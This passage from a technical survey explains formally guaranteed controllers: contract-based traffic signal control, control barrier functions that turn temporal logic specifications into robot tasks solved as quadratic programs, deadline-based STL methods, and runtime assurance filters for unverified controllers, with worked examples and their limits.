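| One controller for the whole network | 1,762 s | 2,878 |
| Separate controllers with contracts | 0.93 s | 3,216 |

Separate controllers are fast enough to run in real time, but they cause about 12% more delay than a single controller, partly because each must allow for the most traffic its neighbours may send. *Efficient Traffic Management*, a project summary by Arcak, Belta and Horowitz, describes contracts that change with current conditions and reduce delay.

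Sadraddini and colleagues also tested their method in VISSIM, a commercial simulator that models individual vehicles and drivers. A simpler optimising controller without the guarantee led to congestion after about 25 steps, while theirs avoided congestion and met every requirement throughout the 15 simulated minutes. The proof does not cover these runs, because the queue model omits some of what happens in the simulator.

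Using such controllers on real streets also raises practical problems. Coogan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that much of the necessary sensing equipment already existed, including wireless sensors in the road surface that estimate queue lengths. But many existing signal systems cannot run new control strategies without expensive hardware upgrades. Responsibility may also be divided, with a state or regional agency running the ramp meters and a local agency running the signals on nearby roads.

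## Controlling robots with barrier functions instead of a finite model

Partitioning the state space soon requires a lot of computation for teams of robots. Srinivasan and Coogan (2019), in *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a controller that needs neither a partition nor an automaton. While the robots move, a computer repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem whose constraints bring the robots closer to their current goal and keep them out of forbidden areas.

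### Staying in a region and reaching one

The model is in continuous time:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift without control, and g(x) determines how the input u affects the state. The model has no disturbance. In the simplest case, ẋ = u, the controller sets the robot's velocity directly.

For each region of interest, the engineer supplies a smooth function h that is nonnegative inside the region and negative outside it. For the unit disc, h = 1 − |x|² works. As the robot moves, h changes at a rate ḣ that depends linearly on u. To keep the state inside the region, the controller chooses an input that satisfies

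ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. If every state has an input that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function, and any continuous controller that obeys the condition keeps the state in the region for ever. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada used such functions for adaptive cruise control in 2014.

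For example, a robot that must stay out of the unit disc can use h = |x|² − 1. With α(h) = h, a robot at (3, 0) may approach the disc at a speed of up to 1.33, but at (1.1, 0) the limit is about 0.1.

This condition does not guarantee that a robot outside a region ever gets in. With α(h) = h, a robot that starts at h = −8 may follow h = −8e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero without reaching it. A finite-time barrier function satisfies a stronger condition:

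ḣ + γ · sign(h) · |h|ʳ ≥ 0, with γ > 0 and 0 ≤ r < 1

A state that starts outside the region at x₀ then enters it within the time

T = |h(x₀)|^(1−r) / (γ(1−r))

and stays there for as long as the controller obeys the condition.

### One step of the controller

Usually many inputs satisfy these conditions, and the controller picks the one with the smallest |u|², a measure of effort. Because |u|² is quadratic and the conditions are linear in u, finding this input is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve in milliseconds.

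Suppose that a robot with velocity control is at (3, 0), its target is the unit disc, γ = 1 and r = 0.5. Then h = 1 − 9 = −8 and ḣ = −2x·u = −6u₁, so the constraint is

−6u₁ − √8 ≥ 0, or u₁ ≤ −0.47

The smallest such input is the velocity (−0.47, 0), which points straight at the disc. The bound on the arrival time is √8/0.5, or about 5.7 time units. The robot takes exactly that long because the QP always selects the slowest speed the constraint allows.

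### From a formula to a list of tasks

Srinivasan and Coogan accept formulas that combine four kinds of requirement: □ψ (always), ◇ψ (eventually), □◇ψ (infinitely often, as in a patrol) and ◇□ψ (always from some time on). A formula may contain several ◇ψ and □◇ψ requirements. Each ψ is a conjunction of observations or their negations, such as "robot 1 is in A and robot 2 is not in B".

The fragment leaves out "next", which has no clear meaning in continuous time. It also leaves out "whenever A, later B", so it cannot express the requirement that a full road later empties. An engineer also cannot use "or" to require that at least one of two robots is outside a corridor at all times, unless a single smooth function h describes that condition.

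An algorithm turns the formula into a list of tasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one". For example, a robot may have to stay out of O always, visit A at some time, eventually remain in D for ever, and visit B and C infinitely often. The tasks are:

1. Reach A while staying out of O.
2. Reach D while staying out of O.
3. Reach B while staying in D and out of O.
4. Reach C while staying in D and out of O.

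After task 4, the controller repeats tasks 3 and 4 forever. A finite start followed by a repeated loop is enough because, if any sequence of observations satisfies an LTL formula, one of this form does too.

Each task has its own QP, with finite-time constraints for reaching the target region and ordinary barrier constraints for the region to stay in. The controller moves on to the next task as soon as the state enters the target region. Srinivasan and Coogan prove that if every QP along the way has a solution, the resulting trajectory satisfies the formula, because the barrier constraints preserve whatever must remain true and the finite-time constraints ensure that every task ends.

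### Letting one robot retreat

A QP has no solution if its constraints contradict each other. Srinivasan, Coogan and Egerstedt had already dealt with one such case in *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates* (2018). Robot 1 must reach A and robot 2 must reach B while they stay within radio range of each other. The range depends on where robot 2 is. If each robot has its own finite-time constraint, each must get closer to its target at every moment. Where the range is short, robot 1 may have to move towards robot 2 and away from A, in which case no input satisfies all the constraints.

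Their remedy is to replace the two finite-time constraints with one constraint on the sum. As long as at least one robot is outside its target, the controller must ensure that

ḣ₁ + ḣ₂ ≥ γ

so robot 1 may retreat if robot 2 makes up for it. The general version allows more than two functions and gives each a positive weight.

The proof that both robots still arrive requires h₁ and h₂ to have upper limits. If the robots were never both in their targets at the same time, h₁ + h₂ would grow by at least γ per time unit and eventually exceed any limit, which is impossible. For a unit disc, h is never more than 1. If both robots start at h = −8 and γ = 1, the sum starts at −16 and cannot exceed 2, so both robots are in their targets within 18 time units. Separate constraints with r = 0 would guarantee arrival within 8, so the extra freedom makes the guaranteed arrival time later.

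In a simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, robot 1 briefly moved away from A while the sum kept rising, and the robots stayed in range throughout. The summed constraint does not always permit every input that the separate constraints permit, although the 2018 paper states that it does. For example, if both robots are at h = −0.01 with γ = 1 and r = 0.5, the separate constraints require each h to grow at a rate of only 0.1, while the summed constraint requires a total rate of 1. The later paper proves the statement under narrower conditions, including r = 0 and all robots being outside their targets.

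### Giving up some safety constraints

Some conflicts have no such solution, for example when forbidden areas completely surround the goal. Srinivasan and Coogan then keep the constraint for reaching the goal but relax each safety constraint i to

ḣᵢ + αᵢ(hᵢ) ≥ −εᵢ

The QP optimizes εᵢ together with u, and its objective includes a penalty ½wᵢεᵢ². A large weight wᵢ heavily penalizes violating constraint i. In the example, the goal lies inside two overlapping unsafe regions, A and B. With a large weight for A and a small one for B, the robot enters through B.

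The theorem no longer applies once an εᵢ is nonzero. This can happen even without a conflict, because a very small violation adds almost nothing to the penalty and may save some effort. A large weight keeps such violations small but does not prevent them.

### Three robots in the Robotarium

Srinivasan and Coogan tested the controller in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory with small wheeled robots that researchers can program. A surveillance robot had to visit two targets and return to base. Two attack robots then had to visit the targets, one each, return to base together, and repeat this cycle forever. The attack robots had to stay within range of each other, and all three robots had to avoid a danger zone.

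The algorithm produced five tasks, three for the surveillance robot and a loop of two for the attack robots. Each QP took 10 to 15 milliseconds. In the run that Srinivasan and Coogan show, the robots stayed within the range limit and out of the danger zone, and one attack robot temporarily moved away from its target to stay in range.

The formula is weaker than this description of the mission. It requires the surveillance robot to visit each target and the base at some time, in any order, and does not require the attack robots to wait. The intended order comes from the task list, because the algorithm puts all one-off visits before the loop and someone had to list the base last among those visits. If the base were listed first, the robot would report before visiting any target, and the run would still satisfy the formula.

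### When a QP has no solution

The theorem assumes that every QP has a solution, but the procedure does not check this before the robots start. Srinivasan's doctoral thesis, *Synthesis of Barrier Certificate-Based Controllers for Safe Robotic Task Execution* (2020), which Coogan supervised, explicitly treats this as an assumption.

The assumption can fail in very simple situations. Suppose that a robot with velocity control starts at (6, 0), its target is the unit disc around the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). With γ = 1, r = 0.5 and α(h) = h, the QP sends the robot straight towards the target, and so towards the obstacle. At about (4.6, 0), the QP stops having a solution. If the robot got as far as (4.5, 0), it would have to approach the target at a speed of at least 0.49, but the safety constraint would allow at most 0.42.

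Sideways motion does not help, because on this line it initially changes neither distance. A steeper α only postpones the conflict, since the permitted approach speed still falls to zero at the obstacle's edge. The relaxed QP has a solution, but for any weight that solution drives the robot into the obstacle, even though there is plenty of room to go around. The QP uses only the robot's current position, whereas a game on a fine enough partition would include the detour.

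If the robot starts slightly off the line, the two constraints no longer oppose each other exactly, and some input satisfies both. That input may have to be very large, and the theory sets no limit on inputs, but real robots have a top speed. In the earlier example, the QP requires a speed of 0.47 at (3, 0). A robot limited to 0.3 cannot move that fast, although it could reach the disc in 6.7 time units at 0.3. Lowering γ to 0.6 reduces the required speed to 0.28 and raises the arrival bound to 9.4, but the engineer has to find such a value.

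The order of the tasks can also affect whether the QPs have solutions, because it determines which obstacles lie between one target and the next. Srinivasan and Coogan list the tasks in an arbitrary order, and Srinivasan and colleagues had earlier left the choice of a good order to future work.

Another gap is that the results on barrier functions assume a continuous controller, but Srinivasan shows that the input jumps between tasks, when a new target replaces the old one. The thesis adds a method for changing tasks smoothly, which produced a continuous input in a test in the Robotarium simulator.

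### Deadlines and alarms

The arrival bound T limits how long a task takes, but LTL cannot express a deadline in seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) can, and its basic statements are inequalities about real-valued signals. The formula ◇[5,15]φ means that φ is true at some time between 5 and 15 time units from now, and □[5,15]φ means that φ is true throughout that interval.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, build the deadline into a barrier function that changes with time. In one example, a robot at (0, 0) must come within 5 units of (10, 0) at some time between 5 and 15. They use

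b(x, t) = 10 − t/3 − |x − (10, 0)|

Keeping b nonnegative confines the robot to a disc around (10, 0) whose radius shrinks from 10 to 5 in 15 time units, so the robot is close enough by the deadline. For several requirements, the method combines the functions into −ln(e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂) + …), which never exceeds the smallest of them, and drops each function once its deadline has passed. In a simulation with five robots, each QP took 5 milliseconds to solve on average.

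Unlike Srinivasan and Coogan, they prove that the controller always has a valid input, but only under strong assumptions. Inputs are again unlimited, the actuators must be able to move the state in every direction, and the engineer must find a suitable b. They also exclude tasks such as reaching (90, 90) while avoiding (50, 50), because the requirements can cancel each other out on the line through the two points. The blocked robot above faces the same geometry. Srinivasan and Coogan note that this approach does not cover tasks that repeat forever.

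Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2020), in *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks*, add reactions to events, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, come within 1 unit of (5, 5) within 10 time steps". They bring back an automaton to track events and select the barrier functions to use at each moment, but they still don't need to partition the state space. The automaton for a task with four robots had 281 states and took 75 seconds to compute.

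Gundana and Kress-Gazit give no guarantee in advance because their robots have limited speeds. Before the run, the software warns the user if two regions that the robots may have to reach together do not overlap. During the run, it compares the remaining distance with the distance a robot can cover at top speed in the time left. If the optimisation problem has no solution, the robots stop and the software reports the problem.

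Another approach is to plan the whole trajectory before the robot moves. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, note that barrier methods require constructing barrier functions first. Their algorithm lists the combinations of conditions that would satisfy an STL formula, such as the three for "visit A at step 1, 2 or 3", one for each step. It ranks the combinations using an approximate trajectory, then searches for an exact trajectory for each in turn until it finds one. This was faster than a mixed-integer formulation in their tests on nonlinear systems with several agents.

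The method handles limits on the inputs, and if the search fails, the user finds out before any robot moves. If the solver is reliable on each combination, the algorithm finds a satisfying trajectory whenever one exists. However, the formula must cover a finite period, and the model does not include disturbances.

### Filters for unverified controllers

Coogan's group has also used temporal logic to supervise controllers that have not been proven correct, such as those based on machine learning. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), Abate, Feron and Coogan introduce a safety controller that keeps a running system from violating its LTL objectives.

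*Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* (Baird and Coogan, 2023) extended the idea to STL. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed input that keeps the requirement achievable. It plans several steps ahead, and the plan must end in a set of states from which a known strategy can satisfy the requirement forever. If the system starts in a safe state, this condition guarantees that the filter always finds a solution, even when its inputs are limited.

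In the example, an output must stay within 10% of 1, but may leave this range for up to two seconds if it then returns for two seconds. The unverified controller pushed constantly upwards. With one-second steps, the filter let the output rise to 2.1 for two seconds and then brought it back to 1.1. Computing each step took 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. The optimisation involves whole-number variables, so it is practical only for fairly simple formulas over short periods.

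Baird and Coogan left bounded uncertainty for future work. Interval STL, which the group also introduced in 2023, replaces uncertain values with intervals. If a sensor can only place the output between 0.95 and 1.05, the output's margin below a limit of 1.1 is between 0.05 and 0.15. Since the whole interval is positive, the output is certain to be below the limit.
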